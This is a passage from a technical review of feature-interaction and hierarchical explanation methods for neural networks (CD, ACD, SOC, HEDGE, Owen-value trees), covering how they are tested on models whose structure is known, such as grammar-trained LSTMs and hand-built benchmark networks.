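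Part of this claim follows from algebra alone, since the Möbius coefficients of all groups inside $S$ always add up to $v(S)$. Zhang's group calls this the universal matching property and states it as a theorem about networks, but it also holds for an untrained network or a list of $2^n$ random numbers, because there are as many coefficients as masks. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* cites the theorem as a reason to treat interactions as the patterns that make up a model's internal logic. The theorem can't support that reading, because the one-unit and two-unit fraud detectors have identical coefficients but different internal logic.

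Ren, Gao and colleagues tested a range of networks on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, and found that most coefficients were near zero. They counted a coefficient as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) tested BERT, an older language model, on 15-token sentences, and found that the salient interactions closely matched the outputs on all 32,768 masks. A random list of numbers would not behave like this, so the finding is informative about trained networks.

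However, even a small percentage of the interactions can be too many for anyone to read as an explanation. In the prompt-sensitivity paper, the top 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's outputs on every mask. But one of its examples, a multiple-choice question with 13 words to mask, has 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% is still nearly 500.

The way of counting also favours sparsity. The prompt-sensitivity paper, by a different team, follows Zhang's group in combining AND interactions with OR interactions, which take effect when any one of their features is present. OR interactions suit a review in which either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough to make it negative. But using both kinds gives twice as many coefficients as there are outputs, so many sets of coefficients fit the outputs exactly, and the extraction method favours a sparse one. *Towards the Dynamics of a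 DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that sparsity extends to OR interactions, because swapping "present" and "masked" turns an OR into an AND. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that nobody has proved sparsity for the two kinds together.

For AND interactions alone, Ren, Gao and colleagues do offer a proof, which rests on three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a certain number of features.
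- The network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts are hidden.

They consider these conditions common. With 20 features and a limit of five per interaction, the first condition alone rules out 98% of all groups. The other two concern masked inputs, so whether they hold may depend on the removal rule as well as on the network.

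Zhang's group also reports that interactions transfer across inputs and networks. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) summarises experiments in which inputs of the same class shared many salient interactions, and a given interaction usually pushed the score in the same direction. In a network that classified three-dimensional shapes, the light and front wheel of a motorbike usually had a positive joint effect. Other work from the group extracted interactions that several networks have in common. These findings support the claim that the scores reflect something real better than the matching theorem does, because the algebra does not require two inputs or two networks to share coefficients.

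The 2026 prompt-sensitivity experiments compared interactions in 50 open language models under prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In the paper's case studies, 60% to 80% of salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Interactions among many words were the least stable. The paper concludes that the models' internal patterns are unreliable.

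The arithmetic used to compute interactions could also produce this pattern. If a new template shifts every masked output slightly and independently, the typical shift in a Möbius coefficient doubles with every two features added to the group. Interactions among large groups would then look unstable even if the model's behaviour had hardly changed. Comparing the masked outputs directly, before computing any interactions, would show how much of the instability comes from the model. Until someone separates the two effects, an analyst who reports an interaction among many words should check that it persists after a trivial change to the prompt.

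## Building a hierarchical explanation

SPEX and similar searches return a flat list of interacting groups. To arrange groups in a tree, an analyst needs a score for any group of features and a rule for which groups to join. Researchers developed most existing methods between 2018 and 2020, mainly on film reviews. The methods differ in what a phrase's score measures, which affects every node of the tree.

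### Tracing a phrase through the network

The earliest trees relied on contextual decomposition (CD). Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sentence one word at a time and update a memory vector after each word. CD removes nothing from the input. It runs the network on the complete sentence and splits every internal vector into two parts,

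$$h=\beta+\gamma$$

where $\beta$ comes from the chosen phrase alone and $\gamma$ is everything that involves other words. At the input, the words of the phrase go into $\beta$ and all other words into $\gamma$. Each operation in the network then needs a rule for passing the two parts on.

Contextual decomposition (CD) splits each number in the network into a part from the phrase, $\beta$, and a part from everything else, $\gamma$. Weight matrices keep the two parts separate, because $W(\beta+\gamma)=W\beta+W\gamma$. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of numbers to control how much of its memory it keeps. The product $(\beta_a+\gamma_a)(\beta_b+\gamma_b)$ has four terms, and CD assigns only $\beta_a\beta_b$ to the phrase. For example, if the numbers are $2+1$ and $3+1$, with the phrase's part first, their product is 12 and the phrase gets $2\times3=6$.

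Activation functions, written $\sigma$, are nonlinear and have no natural split. CD measures how much the phrase changes the activation when the rest of the sentence is present and when it is absent, and averages the two. Without a bias term, this gives

$$\beta'=\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\bigr]$$

which is the phrase's Shapley value in a game played at a single unit, with the phrase and the rest of the sentence as the only players. After the last layer, the output weights turn $\beta$ into the phrase's score.

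CD found structure that word scores missed. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods did not show "favorite" as positive. For negated phrases, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole. The remainder clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". When they scored phrases by deleting words instead, the remainders for the two kinds overlapped around zero.

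*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) cautions that CD is an approximation, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words adds more error. This division can go wrong even in a single unit.

### One unit in two contexts

The CD score was meant to isolate what comes from a phrase, but it changes with the surrounding words. For example, suppose a phrase contributes 1 to the input $z$ of a ReLU unit with no bias, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. If the rest of the sentence contributes 0, the unit outputs 1, and the phrase's CD score is $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1$. If the rest contributes −1, the unit outputs 0, and the phrase's score is $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$.

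Singh and colleagues, who introduced hierarchical explanations, extended CD to image networks and replaced the rule for ReLU units with

$$\beta'=\max(0,\beta),\qquad \gamma'=\max(0,\beta+\gamma)-\max(0,\beta)$$

The rule in agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) assigns 1 to the phrase in both contexts, even though the unit outputs 0 in the second. The parts still sum to the unit's output, because $\gamma'$ is −1, but a phrase's final score can come partly from units that were inactive on the input.

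Both numbers are calculated correctly, but CD's 0.5 is a Shapley value, while ACD's 1 is the phrase's effect with everything else removed. The difference matters in a tree because the reader learns about interactions by comparing a merged group with its parts. In the table, the interaction is the unit's output minus the separate scores for the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

| Rest contributes | Unit's output | CD: phrase, rest | CD: interaction | ACD: phrase, rest | ACD: interaction |
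|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |

In the second context, the rest of the sentence suppresses the phrase completely, and the discrete derivative is −1. ACD's rule gives the correct interaction, but CD gives an interaction of zero because each of its scores already contains half of the suppression.

Adding a bias removes that advantage. ACD divides the bias between the phrase and the rest in proportion to the size of their contributions, so the phrase's share of the input again depends on the context. If the phrase contributes 1 and the bias is 2, the phrase's share is 2 when the rest contributes 1, but 1.5 when the rest contributes 3.

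Singh and colleagues adopted the new rule because of its results, not because of this argument. On a deep network for photographs, the original rule produced unrealistically large scores in regions that should not have mattered, and the new one gave more sensible heat maps. The change made little difference on their smaller networks. A sensible-looking heat map is also only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network.

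### Growing the tree from the bottom

ACD starts by scoring each feature individually. It selects all groups whose scores are within a set percentage of the highest, adds them to the tree, and forms new candidates by extending each group by one adjacent word or image patch. It ranks the candidates by how much the extension raised the score, then repeats the selection. For text, it stops when it has selected every word. For images, it stops after a fixed number of steps and then merges the remaining groups.

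Suppose, for illustration, that "good" scores 1, "very" scores 0.2 and "very good" scores 1.8. Extending "good" to "very good" raises the score by 0.8, and the rule ranks the candidate by this increase. But "very" scores 0.2 on its own, so the interaction is only 0.6. Even in a network with no interactions, the rule would favour extensions by high-scoring words. The order of merging therefore reflects importance as well as interaction. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes the rule as comparing the combined group with the original groups, and the plural suggests subtracting the scores of both parts. Subtracting both would be better for a tree meant to show interactions. An analyst could equally rank the mergers by one of the interaction indices.

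The trees can help find faults in a network. When a network labelled a photograph "puck", ACD showed that it was relying on a hockey player's skates as well as the puck. The score for "puck" rose well above the scores for the other leading classes only when the patch with the skate and the patch with the puck merged. Relying on skates is reasonable for classifying that collection of photographs, but it could cause mistakes elsewhere.

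Singh and colleagues also tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. The students saw explanations from an accurate network and from a copy with some of its weights shuffled, and had to pick the more accurate network. Each question showed one prediction that only the accurate network got right and one that only the shuffled copy got right, so the students couldn't choose by counting correct answers.

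- On film reviews, only ACD and CD did better than guessing. The gap between them was not significant, so there is no evidence that the tree helped beyond the scores it displays.
- On handwritten digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods.
- On photographs, only ACD beat guessing, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

This is a better test than asking people whether they like an explanation, because the answer depends on a fact about the networks. With eleven students, though, it could detect only large differences. In a second task, the students ranked explanations by how much each made them trust the model, and ACD came first on reviews and photographs. Because all the predictions in that task were correct, a method that made every prediction look reasonable would also have done well, though it would be dangerous when the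 model was wrong.

In the last experiment, Singh and colleagues tested the tree's stability. They altered images of digits just enough to change the network's answer, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for ACD, and between 0.13 and 0.26 when the scores came from occlusion. They conclude that the tree reflects fundamental features of the image and not noise. But the noise changed the network's answer, so a faithful explanation should show some effect of it, and a very stable tree might describe the digit more than the network.

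### Averaging over contexts

Jin and colleagues argue that a phrase should keep the same score whatever surrounds it. Otherwise, as on the ReLU unit, nobody can tell how much of a merged phrase's score is new. They define a phrase's importance as its average effect when the neighbouring words vary:

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat c}\bigl[s(p,\hat c,r)-s(\varnothing,\hat c,r)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the network's score, $p$ is the phrase, $\hat c$ is a random replacement for the words next to it, $r$ is the unchanged remainder of the sentence, and $\varnothing$ marks the removed phrase. As the replaced region grows to cover the whole sentence, $\phi(p)$ becomes the average effect of the phrase over all sentences that contain it.

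Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies the formula directly. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", a small language model proposes other words that could stand next to it. SOC runs the network on each version with "very" present and again with padding in its place, and averages the differences. In the main experiments it used 20 samples and varied ten neighbouring words. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) uses the same idea inside the network. It keeps CD's split but changes the rule for activation functions to

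$$\beta'=\mathbb{E}_{h}\bigl[\sigma(h)-\sigma(h-\beta)\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the unit's input in a sampled context.

If the two contexts of the ReLU unit are equally likely, both methods give the phrase a score of 0.5 in either sentence. The phrase gets 0.5 even in the sentence where the rest contributes 0 and the phrase accounts for the unit's entire output of 1. Jin and colleagues accept that their scores describe the model's average behaviour, and believe a tree can turn such scores into an explanation of one prediction. That explanation may not satisfy someone who wants to know what a phrase did in a particular sentence.

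They compared the methods on SST-2, a collection of film reviews whose phrases people have also rated, and on TACRED, where a network names the relation between two people or things in a sentence. BERT is the larger and newer of the two networks.

| Method | Phrases, SST-2, LSTM | Phrases, SST-2, BERT | Words, TACRED, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
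| GradSHAP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The numbers for phrases are correlations with human ratings. If BERT misreads a phrase, a faithful explanation should disagree with the human rating, which would lower its correlation. The numbers for words are correlations with the weights of a separate linear model, a test that goes back to Murdoch and colleagues. Both tests therefore measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

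The word test also favours SOC and SCD by design. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every sentence, so a score averaged over sentences will tend to resemble that weight. On Yelp reviews, a cruder average taken directly from the training texts matched the linear weights better than SOC did (0.73 against 0.70 on BERT, and 0.91 against 0.77 on the LSTM).

The phrase test is weak evidence of how well a method captures interactions. GradSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, scores a phrase by summing its words' scores, so it can't represent interactions. It still beat CD and ACD on BERT and came within 0.07 of SOC. The test also didn't evaluate any method's merging rule, because the phrases came from grammatical trees supplied with the dataset.

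Even so, CD's score of 0.005 on BERT is hard to dismiss, because plain occlusion reached 0.76 on the same network and CD reached 0.65 on an LSTM trained for the same task. CD's rules were designed for LSTMs and probably don't work well on BERT.

A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews together with isolated words whose labels they had reversed. It was as accurate on reviews as before. When words were fed in alone, their scores correlated at −0.38 with the linear weights, while the correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. The scores from isolated words correctly described how the model treated those words alone, but they were not useful for explaining its predictions on reviews. ACD's ReLU rule also measures the effect of a phrase by itself, so it may have the same problem.

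### Splitting from the top

Instead of merging words, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and cut it. Their method, HEDGE, considers every place where it could divide an existing span in two, estimates the interaction across each cut with the Shapley interaction index, and cuts where the interaction is weakest. To save computation it takes only neighbouring spans into account. It repeats this until single words remain, and scores each span by how strongly the network favours the predicted class when padding replaces all other words:

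$$\psi(\text{span})=f_{\hat y}(\text{span})-\max_{y'\neq\hat y}f_{y'}(\text{span})$$

Chen and colleagues argue that cutting a text from the top down is more reliable than merging words from the bottom up. The many small groups at the bottom of a tree make estimates of their interactions less accurate, and errors accumulate as the groups grow. In "a waste of good performance", merging brought "waste" and "good" together only at the top of the tree, whereas cutting isolated "waste of good" halfway down.

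As the paper states the formula, HEDGE minimises the signed interaction rather than its size, so a strongly negative interaction counts as the weakest. In the earlier example, "not" and "interesting" had an interaction of −1.5 on the score for a positive review. If such a phrase appears in a review that the network rates as positive overall, HEDGE would tend to cut between the two words early, separating words that a reader needs to see together. Minimising the absolute value of the interaction would fix this.

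HEDGE did well in its own tests, but most of them barely tested the hierarchy. In one, Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words that each method ranked highest. BERT's confidence on SST fell by 0.479 with HEDGE's ranking and by 0.464 when words were ranked by the effect of deleting each one alone. This test used only the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy. To test phrases, they shuffled the words of each method's top-scoring phrase into other positions. On SST, the LSTM's confidence fell by 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's. On longer reviews, it fell by 0.050 and 0.038.

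In a human test, nine people guessed the network's prediction from a phrase of up to five words. For an LSTM, they were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. For BERT, they were right 75% of the time with HEDGE. The test favored HEDGE because it selects the span that most strongly produces the predicted class when shown alone, which is close to what the participants had to judge.

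### Adding interactions level by level

Mahé, from Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I trust you more?*, builds its hierarchy out of a second model. It samples variations of the input, records the original network's outputs and trains a small network to imitate them in that neighbourhood. Neural Interaction Detection then reads a ranking of interactions from the small network's weights. The bottom level of the explanation is a linear model with one score per feature. Mahé freezes those scores and adds the strongest interactions one at a time, fitting each to whatever the levels below failed to explain:

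$$\phi_K(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{k=1}^{K} g'_k(x_{I_k})+b$$

Here $I_k$ is the $k$-th interacting group. The groups can overlap and needn't consist of neighbouring words, so the result is closer to a stack of levels than a tree. Most usefully, every level has an $R^2$, so a reader can see whether adding another interaction improved the fit and stop if it didn't.

The drawback is that the explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is too wide, the small network finds large, uninformative interactions, so Tsang and colleagues recommend tuning the size for each task. They also ask whether an interaction found in one sentence holds everywhere. For instance, "not" and "bad" nearly always have a positive joint effect, whereas a round yellow shape may be the sun or the moon depending on the sky around it. This seems more careful than SOC's handling of context, because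 it checks whether an effect is general before presenting it as such.

### Trees that come before the scores

Methods for images often fix the tree first and then compute scores that respect it. They use Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The members of a group must arrive together, with no outsiders in between. For a tree that always branches in two, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a simple recursion. If a group splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and feature $i$ is in $T_1$, then

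$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

where $Q$ is the set of features already present. At every branch, the sibling group is either completely present or completely absent. This cuts the computation sharply. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, calculate that 50 features arranged in levels of 2, 5 and 5 need 4,096 evaluations instead of $2^{50}$.

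But the tree also changes the answer. The fraud detector described earlier treats its three conditions identically, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Its Owen values depend on who drew the tree:

| Tree | "Large" | "Foreign" | "Night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "large" with "foreign", then "night" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "foreign" with "night", then "large" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The detector is the same in every row. Owen trees also can't display interactions the way ACD's trees do, because a parent's score is always the sum of its children's. For "not interesting", with the numbers used earlier, the tree would show −1.25 for "not", +0.25 for "interesting" and −1 for the phrase. These scores add up correctly, but they don't show that "not" reverses the effect of "interesting".

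The explanation therefore depends heavily on how the tree is built. The standard SHAP software repeatedly halves an image into smaller rectangles. ShapBPT starts from single pixels and merges adjacent regions of similar colour and compact shape, without using the network. It then uses its limited number of network runs to split whichever region has the highest score so far. Rashid and colleagues make a good case that a tree that follows the outlines of objects reaches the important region with less computation, since the computation required grows about fourfold with each level of depth.

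Rashid and colleagues' evidence on quality is mixed. ShapBPT did best overall on tests that add or delete pixels in order of importance, which at least depend on the network's response. It also did best at matching the outlines of objects, but that test favours a tree built from colour boundaries. The bias remains even though, as they reply, all the methods faced the same conditions, because a faithful map of a network that recognises pucks by the skates should match the puck's outline poorly. In a study with 20 participants, ShapBPT's maps came first in 51% of rankings, which again measures what people find helpful.

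O-Shap uses the network to build its tree. It finds edges in the image, runs the network on each enclosed segment alone, and merges neighbouring segments that get similar scores. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that if the network recognises an object in a small segment, it will also recognise it in the larger segment containing it. The proof assumes that a merged segment's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores. An interaction is a departure from that kind of simple combination, so the guarantee fails where a hierarchy would be most informative. On photographs classified by ResNet50, an older image network, O-Shap matched object outlines better than plain SHAP (0.34 against 0.28) but matched bounding boxes less well (0.47 against 0.61).

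### What the tree itself imposes

In ACD and HEDGE, only neighbouring words can form a group, so a text of 20 words has 210 possible groups rather than more than a million. In "not, for all its charm, a good film", the tree can't join "not" to "good" without including everything in between. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this restriction can make an explanation less faithful, and proposes a way of building trees without it. The objection is sound, because BERT's architecture doesn't confine interactions to adjacent words. However, dropping the restriction makes the search much larger and the tree harder to lay out on a page.

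Merging is also greedy. Each step takes the best merger available and never revisits it, so an early mistake affects every node above it. Splitting from the top down has the same fault in reverse, since two words separated by a split can't be grouped together further down.

More basically, these procedures produce a tidy tree for any input. If a network merely adds up its features, all the interactions are zero, and rounding errors or the strength of single words will determine the tree's shape. If a network has one three-way interaction, a binary tree must still join two of the features first. For the fraud detector, it might join "large" and "foreign", and a reader could mistake the single-unit network for the two-unit one described earlier. It would help to print the size of the interaction at each merger and to compare the tree with one from a network with random weights.

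### Trees for newer models

The experiments with CD, ACD, SOC and HEDGE go no further than BERT, and later work has advanced more with images than with text. Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and on the object detector YOLO11. On Swin, most other methods spread importance over the background, while ShapBPT's maps were clear and focused. Rashid and colleagues count this in ShapBPT's favour, but Swin may really use the background, and the colour-based tree may have hidden this. Comparing the maps with object outlines can't show whether it did.

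*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) develops rules that extend CD to transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current chatbots, but uses them to find which internal components matter for a task rather than to build trees of words. Work on word interactions in larger models, such as SPEX on Llama, has mostly produced flat lists. In their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), which now covers papers up to 2025, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra still consider methods for evaluating explanations immature.

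SOC and HEDGE need only a model's outputs, so an analyst could run either on a current chatbot with little difficulty. The analyst would first have to choose a single number to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. With SOC's settings, scoring the 39 nodes of a ready-made tree over 20 words would then take 1,560 runs. Both methods replace removed words with padding, but attention masking would be safer. The correlations measured on BERT would not indicate how well the adapted method worked, since CD's scores were much worse on BERT than on an LSTM.

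## Testing a method where the right answer is known

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with human ratings, which mainly measures plausibility. A stronger test is to apply a method to a model whose interactions are known and count how many the method recovers. For example, a method that finds no interaction in the three-condition fraud detector is wrong, because the detector contains only an interaction.

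One way to have a known answer is to generate data from a formula, train a model on it and compare the explanation with the formula. However, the model may have learned something other than the formula. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained models on data in which one feature was a near-copy of another. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, relied mainly on one of the two, and the explanation labelled the other inactive in 72% of cases. Anyone who expected both features to count would have marked that explanation wrong, although it described the model correctly.

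A researcher can make it more likely that a network follows the rule by training it until it makes no mistakes on a task that seems solvable only that way. The researcher then knows the network's outputs on ordinary inputs, but not its outputs on masked inputs or its internal steps, and the task may allow a shortcut that the researcher overlooked.

The last possibility is to set a network's weights by hand, or to apply the explanation method directly to a formula. We then know exactly what the model computes, but it may be so different from a trained network that a method works on one and fails on the other.

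Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't determine what the scores should be. The fraud detector is fully known, but its pairs score 0, 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the index. It is therefore safer to test whether a method finds the right groups than whether it produces the right numbers, because testing the numbers favours methods that use the same conventions as the test.

### Small networks that learned a grammar

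Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction methods on small LSTMs with one layer and 20 hidden units. They trained the networks to tell strings of symbols that follow a grammar from strings with a small error. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Because the grammar determines which symbols depend on each other, a faithful method should give those pairs the largest scores.

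Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol $i$, sort its interactions from weakest to strongest and let $R_i(j)$ be the position of its true partner $j$, counting from 0. For a string of $n$ symbols and a set $P$ of true pairs,

$$\mathrm{ARR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\frac{R_i(j)}{n-1}$$

A method gets 1 if it always ranks the true partner first, and about 0.5 if its scores are random. The measure uses only the ranking, so most of the dispute about conventions doesn't affect it, but it doesn't test whether the sizes of the scores are right.

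In the simplest language, the identity rule, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, and everything after them is irrelevant. Jumelet and Zuidema replaced removed symbols with zeros, with symbols from valid strings or with symbols from corrupted strings:

| Method | Valid strings | Corrupted strings | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
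| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Group ablation is simply the drop in output when both symbols are removed. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93.

Some of these results can be checked by hand. Suppose the string begins with *aa* and the baseline with *bb*, and let the output be 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Keeping both symbols gives *aa*, which is valid. Keeping one gives *ab* or *ba*, which is invalid, and keeping neither gives *bb*, which is valid. The discrete derivative is $1-0-0+1=2$. If the baseline begins with *bc* instead, the derivative is $1-0-0+0=1$. The Shapley indices average such derivatives, so they detect the pair with either baseline. Archipelago scores a group by the output when only that group is kept, minus the baseline output, which is $1-1=0$ for *bb*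 and $1-0=1$ for *bc*. That would explain why Archipelago failed with valid strings as baselines and succeeded with corrupted ones.

The same arithmetic makes group ablation's results puzzling. Replacing *aa* with *bb* leaves the output unchanged, so with valid baselines the true pair should get the smallest score by the paper's formula. Jumelet and Zuidema report a perfect 1.00 and don't explain the discrepancy, so group ablation's high scores deserve some caution.

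Their second language consists of nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". Each bracket's true partner is the one that closes or opens it. Here they tried more removal rules, including one designed for the task, which swaps every bracket for the other type:

| Method | Zeros | Drawn separately | Drawn together | Drawn to fit the kept brackets | Swapped type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
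| Archipelago | 0.47 | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.84 |

Changing only the baseline thus raises the Shapley interaction index from near chance to a perfect score on the same network. Swapping the bracket type works because the replacement string is also valid, but nobody knows what the equivalent swap would be for an English sentence. The conditional value function, which draws replacements that fit the kept brackets, scores almost as well without any special knowledge of the task. It was feasible here because Jumelet and Zuidema could list every valid string up to a certain length.

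They argue that perfect accuracy forces a network to rely on the grammar alone, but this isn't quite true for the brackets, because a network could reach 100% by counting them without tracking which bracket closes which. They made each invalid string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. In a network that only counted, a round bracket would interact equally with every round bracket that could close it, and no correct method could pick out the true partner every time. The perfect scores therefore suggest that the network did learn the nesting. If every method had scored 0.7, it would have been impossible to tell whether the methods had failed or the network had been counting.

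A third language, made up of palindromes, gave similar results. With zeros as the baseline, most methods fell below chance. The Shapley interaction index reached 1.00 with baselines from valid strings, and also with symbols drawn together or drawn to fit. Integrated Hessians never scored above 0.69, and Archipelago never scored above 0.72. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that both methods "consistently fail". That is slightly too harsh, because each scored 1.00 once on the identity rule.

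### The attribution generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied four of the methods to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used the output of an automatic parser in place of a known grammar. The parser links each word to the word it depends on, and they measured how highly each method ranked those links.

| Method | Zeros | Padding | Words drawn separately | Words drawn together |
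|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

The order of the baselines has reversed. Zeros, the worst baseline for brackets, are now the best for the two Shapley indices and Integrated Hessians. Sampling the words jointly lowers group ablation's score from 0.94 to chance.

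This may be because results from small networks don't predict how a method will behave on a larger one. Or perhaps they do, and RoBERTa uses the parser's links less than a linguist would expect. Jumelet and Zuidema leave both possibilities open. They use the term "attribution generalisation problem" for the wider question of whether findings about explanation methods on small controlled models carry over to large ones.

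The RoBERTa scores measure only agreement with the parser, so they don't settle that question. Some of the agreement may come from distance, since a word is often close to the word it depends on. Ranking every pair of words by distance alone would show how much. The correlation between a sentence's score and the model's judgement of its acceptability was only 0.14, so the structure the methods found had little to do with the prediction.

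### When the scoring rule picks the winner

Several benchmarks compare exact numbers for single features. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used 2,000 random formulas, along with additive models and networks trained on real data. All were sums of separate terms, some with several features in one term, so the contribution of every term was known exactly. The explanations came from five methods:

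- SHAP.
- SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features.
- LIME.
- MAPLE, which also fits local linear models.
- Partial dependence, the average prediction as one feature varies.

Single-feature scores can't be compared directly with a term such as $2x_2x_3$, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the scores of all features that share a term and compare the total with that term's contribution. This test is lenient, because scores can match perfectly and still misrepresent how the features act, as in Sivill and Flach's model $x_1+2x_2x_3$. All three Shapley values there are 1, so the totals are 1 and 2, the same as the terms' contributions.

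On the real tabular datasets, SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth was at most 0.003, where 0 means the scores are in exactly the right proportions. LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95 and partial dependence's from 0.28 to 0.82. On the random formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions.

SHAP's lead follows largely from its axioms. When features are removed interventionally, the linearity, dummy and efficiency axioms together guarantee that the Shapley values of the features in a separate term add up to that term's contribution, measured from its average. So exact Shapley values can't fail this test, and any error SHAP shows comes from estimating them. SHAPR did worse, at 0.11 to 0.21, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. But SHAPR accounts for dependence between features by removing them conditionally, which can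 give credit to a feature the model never reads, as in Janzing and colleagues' example. This test counts such credit as an error because its ground truth comes from the model's formula.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (*XAI-Units*, 2025) built networks by hand to isolate one kind of behaviour at a time, and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature decides which of two weights applies to a numeric feature, much as age might change how salary counts towards a credit score. In the conflict test, one feature cancels another. The table gives the mean squared error of the attribution scores, where lower is better.

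| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which both pass signals back through the network, were perfect on the interaction in the hand-built network but lost their whole advantage in the trained one. On the conflict, they did about three times as badly on the hand-built network as on the trained one. Shapley value sampling, which only uses outputs, hardly changed between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation in the hand-built network sets the gradients of its hidden units to zero, while a trained network spreads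 the same behaviour over many units. Testing on a network with hand-set weights may therefore make a method look better or worse than it would on a trained one.

The Shapley sampling method's error of 0.073 on the interaction is mostly due to convention. With the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients have the same total, so they can differ only in how they divide it, and the benchmark divides it as integrated gradients does. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, so most of the gap between their errors on the conflict test (0.470 for KernelSHAP and 0.055 for sampling) must be estimation error.

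The tests also uncovered a software bug. On a task where some features were irrelevant by design, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a widely used library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero once they fixed the bug. Without a known answer, the faulty scores would have looked like another disagreement between methods.

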